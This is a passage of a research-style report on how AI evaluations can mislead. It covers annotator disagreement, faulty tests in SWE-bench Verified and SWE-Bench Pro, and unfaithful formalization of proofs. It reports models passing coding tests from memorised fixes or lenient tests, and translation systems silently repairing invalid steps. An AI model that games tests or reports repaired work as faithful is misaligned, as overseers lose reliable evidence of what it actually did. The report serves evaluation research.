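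The charge that distributions preserve error and prejudice is harder to answer. Suppose the 100 people had instead judged whether antibiotics cure colds, and 60 had correctly said no. A system that predicts 100% "no" is correct but gets a distance of 0.4, while one that reproduces the 60/40 split, including the misconception, gets a perfect 0. Similarly, if many annotators think a dialect sounds rude, a model gets a better score for reproducing their prejudice.

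Plank's definition excludes errors, but Plank says separating them from real variation remains a challenge. Aroyo and Welty flag annotators who consistently disagree with the crowd and rarely agree with any other individual. They report that their measures are over 90% effective at finding low-quality workers. Their method can catch someone who clicks at random, but not 40 people who share a false belief.

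For a question like the one about antibiotics, evaluators should consult the medical evidence, not a poll. They can keep prejudiced labels to learn how common prejudice is, without rewarding a model for matching them. But they then need a standard other than the distribution of labels for deciding which views to leave out. That decision also depends on why people disagree, and *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) argues that some common assumptions about the causes still need attention.

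The split also depends on whom the evaluator asks. If 20 of the 100 annotators had come from the first country and 80 from the second, only 42 would have found the joke offensive, and the majority answer would have changed. A single reference answer depends just as much on the choice of annotators, but it hides that choice. If the evaluator keeps the individual labels and records each annotator's country, anyone who thinks the mix is wrong can recalculate the result with a different one. This is one reason Plank urges researchers to publish individual labels with information about the annotators.

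However, recalculating can't add the views of people who weren't asked. CoVal's participants were all volunteers, and Hitzig and colleagues say their sample of about 1,000 can't support strong claims about how people in general would respond.

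## Why annotators disagree, experts included

Annotators can disagree about a label because someone made a mistake or because competent people can defend different answers. Evaluators should correct mistakes, but they lose information if they replace a defensible answer. The dispute over whether to keep one reference answer or several is therefore partly about how much disagreement is error, an empirical question that few studies have tried to answer. In one closely studied dataset, between a third and nearly two thirds of the disagreement is error, depending on who decides what counts as an error.

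### Annotators, items and tasks

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, reviewed more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and traced it to the annotators, the items they label and the design of the task. The table gives an example of each main cause. The examples come from that survey, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

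| Cause | Example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator: attention | Someone marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true one day and false the next | Repeat some items to catch careless work |
| Annotator: expertise | Someone with no medical training always marks "Vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures" false | Recruit or train people who know the subject |
| Annotator: values | One person wants a chatbot to correct a user who says the Earth is flat, and another is happy for it to change the subject | Decide openly whose values the label should reflect, or report both |
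| Annotator: background | People from a neighborhood read its gang slang differently from academics | Include annotators who know the community |
| Item: ambiguity | "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" | Reword the item or accept both readings |
| Item: missing context | "Take two more tablets" is safe or dangerous depending on how many the patient has already taken | Supply the context, then check that agreement improves |
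| Task: guidelines | A ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a history lesson may quote a slur | Write a rule for such cases |
| Task: label scheme | Annotators have to call a question true or false | Add a label that fits |
| Task: interface | A message and a chatbot's reply appear above a single "unsafe" button, and some people rate the message | Give each its own button |

The causes of disagreement can combine. The same text can be clear for one task and ambiguous for another. For example, most people would agree on whether a joke contains a swear word, but not on whether it is offensive.

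Xu and Jurgens also distinguish systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation. They cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If so, two people with identical views would also disagree with each other about 25% of the time, so some disagreement can occur without any difference between the annotators.

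Annotators' race, gender and politics are linked to how they label hate speech and toxicity, but such traits don't consistently explain differences on less charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are. A more varied panel may therefore change toxicity labels but have little effect on word similarity ratings.

### Do the splits survive more labels?

Much of the work on separating these causes uses natural language inference, in which annotators read two statements and decide whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it unsettled. In one item, a speaker complains that a place isn't large enough and recalls that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". The second statement is "It doesn't hold many people." Forty thousand may not be many for a stadium, and three of five annotators said that the second statement followed from the first. The other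 two said that the first contradicted it.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 pairs of statements from each of five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters and unusable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

The researchers reasoned that if disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair would scatter around a single peak. For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and tested whether a curve with one peak or several predicted them better. About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second peak. In one of these, the ratings depended on whether annotators thought swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs had one peak, so a single label would have summarized their ratings fairly.

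A second peak in the ratings suggests that the disagreement would recur with new raters. Both groups aren't necessarily right, because a misunderstanding shared by a fifth of the raters would also produce one.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether more context reduces disagreement. Raters judged either two single words, such as "boating" and "picnicking", or sentences containing them, or a sentence with a paragraph of context. Disagreement increased with context, and the variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain some of this. But the evidence for separate peaks in the ratings also increased between words and sentences, and tiredness alone should not cause that. People probably rely on a word's usual meaning when they see it alone, while a longer text gives them more to interpret differently.

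Most inference datasets had only five labels per item, which is too few to tell real disagreement from chance. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test of five easy items. One item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer, and the researchers blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right.

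The majority label among the 100 new annotators differed from that of the first five on 25% of the items from one dataset and 32% from the other. Some of the original disagreements almost disappeared. Three of the first five annotators had said that a woman wearing headphones was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said that this couldn't be determined from the description. The new annotators were still divided on other items, and split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding with a parachute was "falling to safety".

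Nie and colleagues then had 100 different people label 200 items from each dataset. The two crowds divided in nearly the same proportions, so the splits did not depend on which people took part. However, the two crowds' majority answers differed on 6% of the items from one dataset and 14% from the other. For closely divided items, even 100 votes may not show which answer most people would choose.

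### Looking for the reasons

The new dataset, ChaosNLI, gave other researchers items on which people reliably disagree. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 450 of them, along with 60 items that had no majority label. They identified ten possible reasons for disagreement and grouped them into three classes. The table shows how often each reason applied to the items with 100 labels. Some items had more than one reason.

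| Class | Reasons | Total | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain meaning | Likely but uncertain inferences (165), vague or ambiguous words (124), implied meanings (24), typos and fragments (22), presuppositions (12) | 347 | Someone says "It's absurd" and Sir James nods. Does he think it's absurd? |
| Gaps in the guidelines | Whether two phrases refer to the same thing (75), questions in place of statements (15), which time is meant (12) | 102 | Some people cannot restrict a product's release once it is out. Is it true that "they cannot restrict" it? |
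| Annotators' habits | Overlooking small additions (51), answering "true" when the statements share many words (8) | 59 | The second statement adds "said the report", though the first mentions no report |

On the item about the report, 97 of the 100 annotators answered "true", although the second statement does not strictly follow from the first. So near-unanimous agreement can also come from a shared habit.

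These counts do not show how much of the disagreement is error, because Jiang and de Marneffe inferred the reasons from the texts without asking the annotators, and so could not detect lapses of attention. They also note that similar splits can mean different things. Every annotator may think that Sir James *probably* agrees but have to choose between "true" and "unsettled". On the item about the release, annotators may be confident of their answers but have different times in mind. A slider would let them express their uncertainty about Sir James, while stating the time would remove the ambiguity about the release.

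Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate errors from defensible answers by having the annotators review their own work:

1. Four annotators labelled 500 ChaosNLI items. They could choose several labels for an item, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each.
2. At least a month later, all four reviewed the 1,933 explanations without names attached, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.
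3. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

Some errors were plain slips. One explanation for an item about Jesuits in Asia referred to a speaker who "does not understand". It apparently belonged to another item, and all four annotators rejected it, including the one who had written it.

The 500 items began with 878 distinct labels, which is 378 more than one each. By the annotators' judgments of their own explanations, 129 labels were errors, equal to about a third of that surplus. Under a different rule, which keeps a label only if at least two of the other three annotators accept one of its explanations, 236 labels go, or 62% of the surplus. Krippendorff's alpha for the remaining labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50 under the first rule and 0.69 under the second. (Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors in 188 items, or 37.6%.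 That figure seems to include every item with any rejected explanation, since only 129 labels meet their definition of an error.)

Both estimates have weaknesses. People may not recognize their own mistakes, and colleagues may outvote a defensible minority view. For example, one text said that newspaper inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents". One annotator answered that this contradicted the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5, but rejected their own explanation on review. Two others found the explanation convincing. The items also came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so the share of errors could differ on ordinary items.

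Chew and colleagues reanalyzed the reviews to find out what the disagreement depended on. They start from a model that survey researchers use for errors in people's answers:

observed label = true label + difficulty of the item + habits of the annotator + chance on the day

The analysis then allows for the possibility that some pairs of annotators understand each other better than other pairs do. In 7,710 verdicts on whether an explanation made sense, about 49% of the variation that could be attributed to a source came from the reviewer, 40% from the item, 10% from the pairing of reviewer and writer, and 1% from the writer.

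Chew and colleagues conclude that separate truths for each annotator describe this dataset better than a single shared truth, but this is doubtful by their own test. The test requires variation from writers and pairings to be much larger than variation from items, and it was much smaller. They also rely on differences between reviewers, but those mostly mean that some reviewers were stricter than others, which can happen even when reviewers understand the sentences the same way. Four annotators are too few for a precise estimate of how much annotators differ.

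### Texts that divide people and models

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) examined whether models have trouble with the same items as people. They used 14 classification tasks from political science, such as recognizing negative campaigning, with 100 texts each. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled the texts using the same instructions. The researchers didn't discuss difficult cases with each other.

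For each text, the researchers set one coder aside, checked whether the other two agreed, and measured how often the models matched the coder set aside. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, the models matched that coder 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. On the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts on which people disagreed. On average, they disagreed about as much as in an 11–2 vote on those texts, and less than in a 12–1 vote on the rest.

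Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign that the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and instructions, but difficult items also lead to more mistakes. People and a weak model multiplying without a calculator would disagree more about 47 × 86 than about 3 × 4, even though each problem has only one answer.

An experiment that revised the instructions gives better evidence. On one task, judging whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics, the coders' alpha was only about 0.27. After the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, the same coders relabelled the same texts and alpha rose to 0.64, so much of the original disagreement probably came from the instructions. However, the coders had seen the texts before and belonged to the team that wrote the new rules, so newcomers might improve less. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders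 when given the longer instructions, but two weaker ones did worse.

Oesterling and colleagues try to identify the causes from the labels alone. They first had five models label chatbot replies about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Any two of the models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the items. These were older models, including GPT-4o and several small Qwen models, so the rate may be different now. The researchers then separated causes in human labels from another dataset:

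1. They listed concepts that might occur in a conversation, such as the model changing the subject, and recorded which ones each conversation contained.
2. For each annotator, they found simple rules that predicted the labels, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject".
3. They did the same for a set of labels from safety experts.
4. They picked out the rules that fitted the annotator but not the experts, and read the conversations where those rules applied.

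In a test, GPT-4o labeled items once as though weapons were harmless and once as though drugs were. The resulting rules revealed the difference.

The human dataset, DICES, has 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. The rules pointed to three causes of disagreement:

- Some annotators had misunderstood the task. They marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were supposed to judge only the model's reply. This calls for clearer instructions.
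- The safety policy was unclear. Some annotators marked replies unsafe if the model changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy didn't specify whether that was acceptable. This calls for a new rule.
- Groups of annotators had different priorities. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat, the model later answered kindly and turned the conversation to Mount Everest. Millennials saw this as unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. This calls for a decision about how to represent both groups.

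Two of these findings involve changing the subject, but Oesterling and colleagues attribute one to an unclear policy and the other to values. They acknowledge that these causes are hard to separate, since clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Their method can identify what an annotator reacts to, but someone still has to judge why.

### When the annotators are experts

Hiring experts should reduce disagreement caused by ignorance, but experts still differ in how strict they are and how they interpret the task. This happens in many fields, including among maintainers and auditors who review software.

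Translation offers an unusually clear comparison between experts and other raters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in ten sets of translations, some human and the rest machine, for each of two language pairs. A minor error usually counted as 1 point, a major error as 5, and a completely garbled passage as 25. The researchers compared these results with ratings from WMT, an annual translation competition. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine, below every machine. The professionals ranked both human translations at the top, with about 3.4 and 3.6 error points per passage, compared with 5.0 for the best machine.

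Some of this reversal could be due to the method, because the crowd workers had compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original. But Freitag and colleagues also had other crowd workers and professionals use the same seven-point scale. For English to German, the crowd workers hardly distinguished between translations that professionals thought very different in quality. The crowd workers' average scores ranged from 4.9 to 5.3, while the professionals' ranged from 3.3 to 5.2.

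The professionals also differed among themselves. For Chinese to English, the strictest gave an average of 6.3 error points per passage and the most lenient gave 3.5, a wider gap than the one between the human translations and the best machine. This barely distorted the ranking, because each professional rated all ten versions of the same documents, so a strict rater was strict with every system. Evaluators who only want to compare systems can use this design without getting the experts to agree.

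In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether answers from five models were correct. They agreed only 80% to 89% of the time, with average kappas between 0.56 and 0.66, even though they just had to mark answers, not examine or treat patients. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians also disagree on 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench.

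Medical disagreement can be less serious than such figures make it look. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. They agreed directly on 326 of 500 items, or 65%. Among the disagreements that went to adjudication, 39% were between equivalent answers and another 36% made no clinical difference. Only 8% were clinically significant, which is at most 15 of the 500 items. The rest included disagreements over ambiguous questions, answers that differed in detail, and cases where one expert gave no answer.

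Experts may also disagree because they are answering different questions. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) describes a benchmark for models that advise on cancer treatment. One oncologist agreed with the benchmark's label on all 50 cases reviewed, and another agreed on 34. Nine of the second oncologist's 16 disagreements were on cases that the benchmark labelled as having insufficient information. The paper suggests that one oncologist may have applied the study's definitions strictly while the other considered preferred practice. This seems plausible, since doctors often have to make recommendations with incomplete information. If so, more medical training would not reduce the disagreement, though reminding annotators of the definitions might.

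In law, *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) classifies the causes of disagreement over which parts of a case explain its outcome. Some are general, such as ambiguous texts and imprecise labelling schemes, and others are specific to this task.

Judges can disagree without being careless or poorly trained. In 2017, for example, the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that the government needed Parliament's approval to begin leaving the European Union. The ruling still settled the law, so an annotator who now labelled the dissenting answer as the legal position would be wrong.

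### Is human agreement a ceiling?

A model's score can meaningfully exceed the rate at which people agree with one another, though researchers often treat that rate as the upper limit. When two people make independent mistakes, they can agree with each other less often than either would agree with a perfect model. The physicians in the earlier example agreed with each other only 76% of the time, but each was right 86% of the time and so would have agreed with a perfect model 86% of the time.

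A model can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the best model judge on one task agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time, while the physicians agreed with one another 77% of the time. No model matched the physicians' agreement on every one of the five tasks. If the scores had been yes-or-no verdicts with independent mistakes, these figures would mean the physicians were right about 87% of the time and the model about 94%.

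The same figures could also arise if nobody was wrong, and on each question 87% of physicians held one reasonable view and 13% held another. Two physicians would still agree 77% of the time, but the 94% would only measure how often the model matched the majority. The two explanations call for different responses, but the rate of agreement alone cannot show which is right.

If annotators disagree because of independent mistakes, adding annotators makes the majority label more accurate. When each annotator is right 86% of the time, the majority of three is right 95% of the time, and the majority of five 98%. Adding annotators doesn't correct mistakes that most of them share. Where opinion is reasonably divided, more votes measure the division more precisely but don't establish a single right answer.

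Adjudication can raise the ceiling too, if discussion or a second look at the evidence shows which answer is right. It worked well for many of the myeloma records, where most disputes were about wording or trivial differences. But in a smaller set of records in the same study, the experts agreed directly on 67% of the items, settled another 22%, and excluded the remaining 11% without resolving them.

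Better guidelines raised the political scientists' agreement substantially, but they can also change what the labels measure. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a keyword-counting rule is easy to apply consistently but may miss the concept the researchers care about.

Experts don't need to agree when a later outcome or an independent check can establish the right answer. Two radiologists may disagree about whether a shadow on a scan is cancer, but a biopsy can usually settle it, and an evaluator can then score both radiologists and the model against the result. This kind of scoring can show that a model is better than the experts. On the unpublished physics problems described earlier, GPT-6 Astra was right about several that the physicists had first solved incorrectly.

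Outcomes are less useful for judging advice, because good advice can be followed by bad luck. A surgeon may be right to recommend an operation with a 1% risk of death even if the patient dies. To judge the recommendation, an evaluator would need results from many similar patients, or experts who assess it without knowing how the case ended.

The ceiling is hardest to raise when people's judgments are the only evidence and competent people would still disagree after reading clear instructions and hearing one another's reasons. Whether a joke is offensive may be such a question.

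## Does passing an oracle show that the output is correct?

Evaluators trust test suites and proof checkers more than most oracles because their verdicts don't depend on people agreeing. In 2026, several groups found problems with both. Test suites often reject correct programs and sometimes accept faulty ones. Proof checkers are almost never wrong about whether a proof is valid, but the theorem they check may not be the one people intended.

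### How SWE-bench scores a code change

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, measures whether a model can fix real software. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each problem pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the change that resolved it.

The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes its own change. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests:

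- Tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved.
- Tests that pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to show that the change has not broken anything else.

The model never sees the tests, and its change counts as correct only if they all pass. The project's programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not every possible fix for the same issue.

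Some of the tests could therefore reject other correct solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers began routinely reporting scores on this smaller set when they announced new models.

### Tests that reject correct code

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tests had caused the slowdown. The company had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them.

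| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow tests, which require a particular way of writing the code | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A narrow test can reject correct code. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, can draw diagrams of a program, and a user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to include the types that programmers note beside their variables. The programmer who added this feature created a function called "get_annotation", which the tests import by name, but the issue never mentions that name. A model could write code that produces exactly the diagram the user wanted and still fail, because the tests stop with an error before they check any diagram.

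The example of a wide test comes from sympy, a computer algebra system. One of its functions finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The programmer who fixed this resolved two other issues in the same change, and the tests cover all three. In the benchmark, models receive only the report about zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

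The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and unfair tests are a common reason for failing. The rate for the whole benchmark is at least 82 out of 500, or about 16%, which assumes that none of the other 362 problems has a fault. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%, which is not far above the best score at the time.

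An audit of failures also misses tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass those problems. The audit showed that SWE-bench Verified is an incomplete oracle, because it rejects correct changes, but could reveal little about whether the oracle is sound.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and fixes in training, which is another reason to be suspicious of passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A remembered fix can still be correct, so this is more a reason to doubt that a score measures a model's skill than to doubt that the code works.

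### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

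An automated filter flagged 286 tasks that might be faulty. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. These are minimum figures too, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

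Many of the faults were again overly strict tests or requirements missing from the description. This audit also covered tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. For example, one task is to change the forum software NodeBB so that people can register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so a change that still requires one can pass.

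A test can even require the wrong behavior. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has a rule that checks that a value is *not* in a list. Its programmers first wrote the rule backwards and corrected it later, but the benchmark copied the early tests. One of them requires the rule to return "false" for the value 3 and a list of 5, 3.14159 and 4, even though 3 is not in the list, so a model that writes the rule correctly will fail.

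A model can pass tasks that the engineers called broken. One that passes 80.3% of the tasks fails only 144, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 they called broken. Lenient tests can account for about 69 of these. In the rest, the model must have met requirements that were missing, misleading or too strict, whether by following the project's conventions, by luck or from memory.

### What maintainers would accept

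A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into its code, judge changes by a different standard from its tests. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Changes written by people were mixed in, and the maintainers knew this but not which ones they were. They chose either to merge each change, meaning add it to the project, or to ask for revisions.

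Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers treated 68% as the best rate that anyone could expect and adjusted the models' results to match:

adjusted merge rate = share of the model's changes accepted / share of the human changes accepted

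If maintainers would merge a model's changes for 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. A change that fails the tests counts as one that the maintainers would not merge. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

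The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the 50% in the example would become 62% at the low end of that range and 42% at the high end. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones.

The researchers also assumed that a change that fails the tests would never deserve merging. They checked 27 issues, not chosen at random, and found one where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. OpenAI's audit suggests that tests reject acceptable changes more often than that. If so, the true merge rates are higher and the gap is smaller.

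Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes: the change did not resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. A change rejected only for quality may still work, so the gap is not the share of passing changes that don't work. Users may never notice a long-winded function, but the maintainers have to work with it. Whether such a change is correct depends on whether the task was to fix the bug or to write something the project could adopt.

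The researchers don't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would usually get comments and revise. The researchers expect that better instructions would resolve many of the complaints. They found only weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

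### When the formal statement is not what was meant

A mathematical proof covers every case, while tests cover only a sample. But a proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes a formal statement. Someone has to translate the original claim into that statement. Language models now do much of this translation, which researchers call autoformalization. A translation is faithful if it means the same as the original claim.

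*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus. The claim is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1.) The paper compares three translations into Lean:

| Formal version, in words | True? | Faithful? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the set has at least one point, then some point x in it has f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in the set | Yes | Yes |
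| The same, without requiring the set to have a point | No, because an empty set has no x | No |
| For every point y in the set, some x has f(x) ≥ f(y) | Yes, because x can be y itself | No |

Lean would never accept a proof of the second version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. The third version is more dangerous because it is true and takes one line to prove. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted "the extreme value theorem" would be misled.

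The second version is also the most literal translation, since the English sentence leaves out the requirement that the set be nonempty, which mathematicians take for granted. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao et al., 2026) argues more generally that a statement gets its meaning from surrounding definitions and unstated conventions, and includes these in its benchmark of 460 translations.

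Checking that a formal statement compiles is a poor substitute for checking its meaning. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a study in which an agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, counts a statement as correct only if it compiles and matches the meaning of the original.

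### Translations that repair mistakes

Unfaithful translation is especially harmful when the aim is to find errors. Some researchers want to check a model's reasoning by translating each step into Lean and trying to prove it. If the translation corrects a mistake, the proof will succeed even though the original step was wrong.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested eight translation systems for this fault. They took reasoning steps that people had marked as valid and altered them so that they should be invalid. One valid step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, which is right because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The altered step replaced 45 with 51. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, translated the altered step with x as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption,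 so the false step became provable. Kimina correctly made x a real number when it translated the original step.

To measure such faults without human labels, Cornish and colleagues have a program try to prove or disprove each translation. They count three kinds of failure: valid steps whose translation is false, invalid steps whose translation is provable, and steps for which the system produces no usable translation. For example, if 4 of 100 valid steps have false translations, 30 of 100 steps altered to be invalid have provable ones, and 10 of the 200 have no usable translation, the system was unfaithful at least 44 times out of 200, or 22%.

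The true rate could be higher than the estimate, because the method misses translations that change the meaning of a step but not whether it holds. A system that translated every valid step as "0 = 0" and every invalid one as "0 = 1" would get a perfect result. The true rate could also be lower if some alterations left the step valid, as can happen when a program changes a number in a sentence.

All four systems trained specifically for translation often corrected errors silently, and the ones that performed best on valid steps did so most often. This may be because a system trained mostly on true theorems can learn to produce true theorems. The four general models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, silently corrected errors much less often.

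A newer system had the same weakness on a smaller scale. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that checks students' proofs written in ordinary language. Experts judged that it handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). One cause was a loop that revises each Lean translation until it compiles. If a student's mistake prevents compilation, the loop may remove the mistake, even though the model is instructed to keep the student's meaning.

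Some bad translations can be detected because they allow more than one answer to a problem that has only one. For example, if a problem asks for the positive number whose square is 9 and the translation leaves out "positive", Lean will accept proofs for both 3 and −3. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) flags any statement for which two different answers pass. It flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. For a group of specialized translators, some answer passed for 46% of the statements and two different answers passed for 5.4%, so about one in eight of the statements with a passing answer was flagged. The test can't detect a translation that allows only one answer when that answer is wrong.

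Famous theorems are much safer because people can read the statement themselves. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, and its formal statement takes a line or two. The intermediate theorems don't need to match anything in a textbook, as long as the final one follows from them.

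### What the proofs about 123 libraries establish

Software rarely has such a short and familiar statement of what it should do. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells software verification, describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a program that keeps copies of data consistent across computers. Claude returned essentially the description from the appendix of the original paper on Etcd's method. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A proof about it would have been valid but nearly useless to anyone running Etcd.

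Anthropic and its partner Theorem avoided this problem by working directly on compiled programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the process worked:

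1. The libraries already had fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. The researchers compiled each harness and its library into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. They added standard checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes.
2. Software combined this program with formal models of the processor and the Linux operating system, and generated the theorem that the program never crashes.
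3. Claude wrote a proof for Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked it. A typical proof had about 600,000 lines.
4. If Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version.

This produced proofs for 239 entry points, each of which is one harness's way into a library. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes that random testing is unlikely to reach. The guarantee is strong, but it has clear limits:

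| | What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Use of the library | The sequence of calls in the harness | Other sequences, and calls with other settings |
| Faults | Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that no assertion checks |
| Computer | The model of a single-threaded Linux program on RISC-V | Programs that run several threads at once, and other processors |
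| Version | The compiled program, including any repairs | The original library, if Claude had to repair it |

Lim and colleagues made up a small library to show how much the second row can matter. Its read function copies the next part of a file and should never copy more than remains, but it mistakenly limits each copy to the length of the *whole* file. The harness opens a file, reads once and closes it. On a first read, the whole file remains, so the limit is right and the proof succeeds for every input.

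If another program makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte file, the first works correctly, but only 24 bytes remain for the second. Because 40 is less than the file's full size, the function still copies 40 bytes, including 16 from memory beyond the end of the file. Attackers can exploit such errors to steal data. The proof is still valid because the harness never reads twice.

The third row leaves out logic bugs, in which a program runs without crashing but does the wrong thing, such as a payment system that subtracts a refund instead of adding it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. For example, a harness may compress a file, decompress it and confirm that the result matches the original, and the proof then establishes this as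 well.

Proof seems to work very well within its limits. *log who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The tests found bugs only in code the proofs didn't cover, in an unverified part that reads files and in Lean's runtime system. Those bugs could still affect users of the library. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, suggests that people name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified".

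### Can people repair the oracles?

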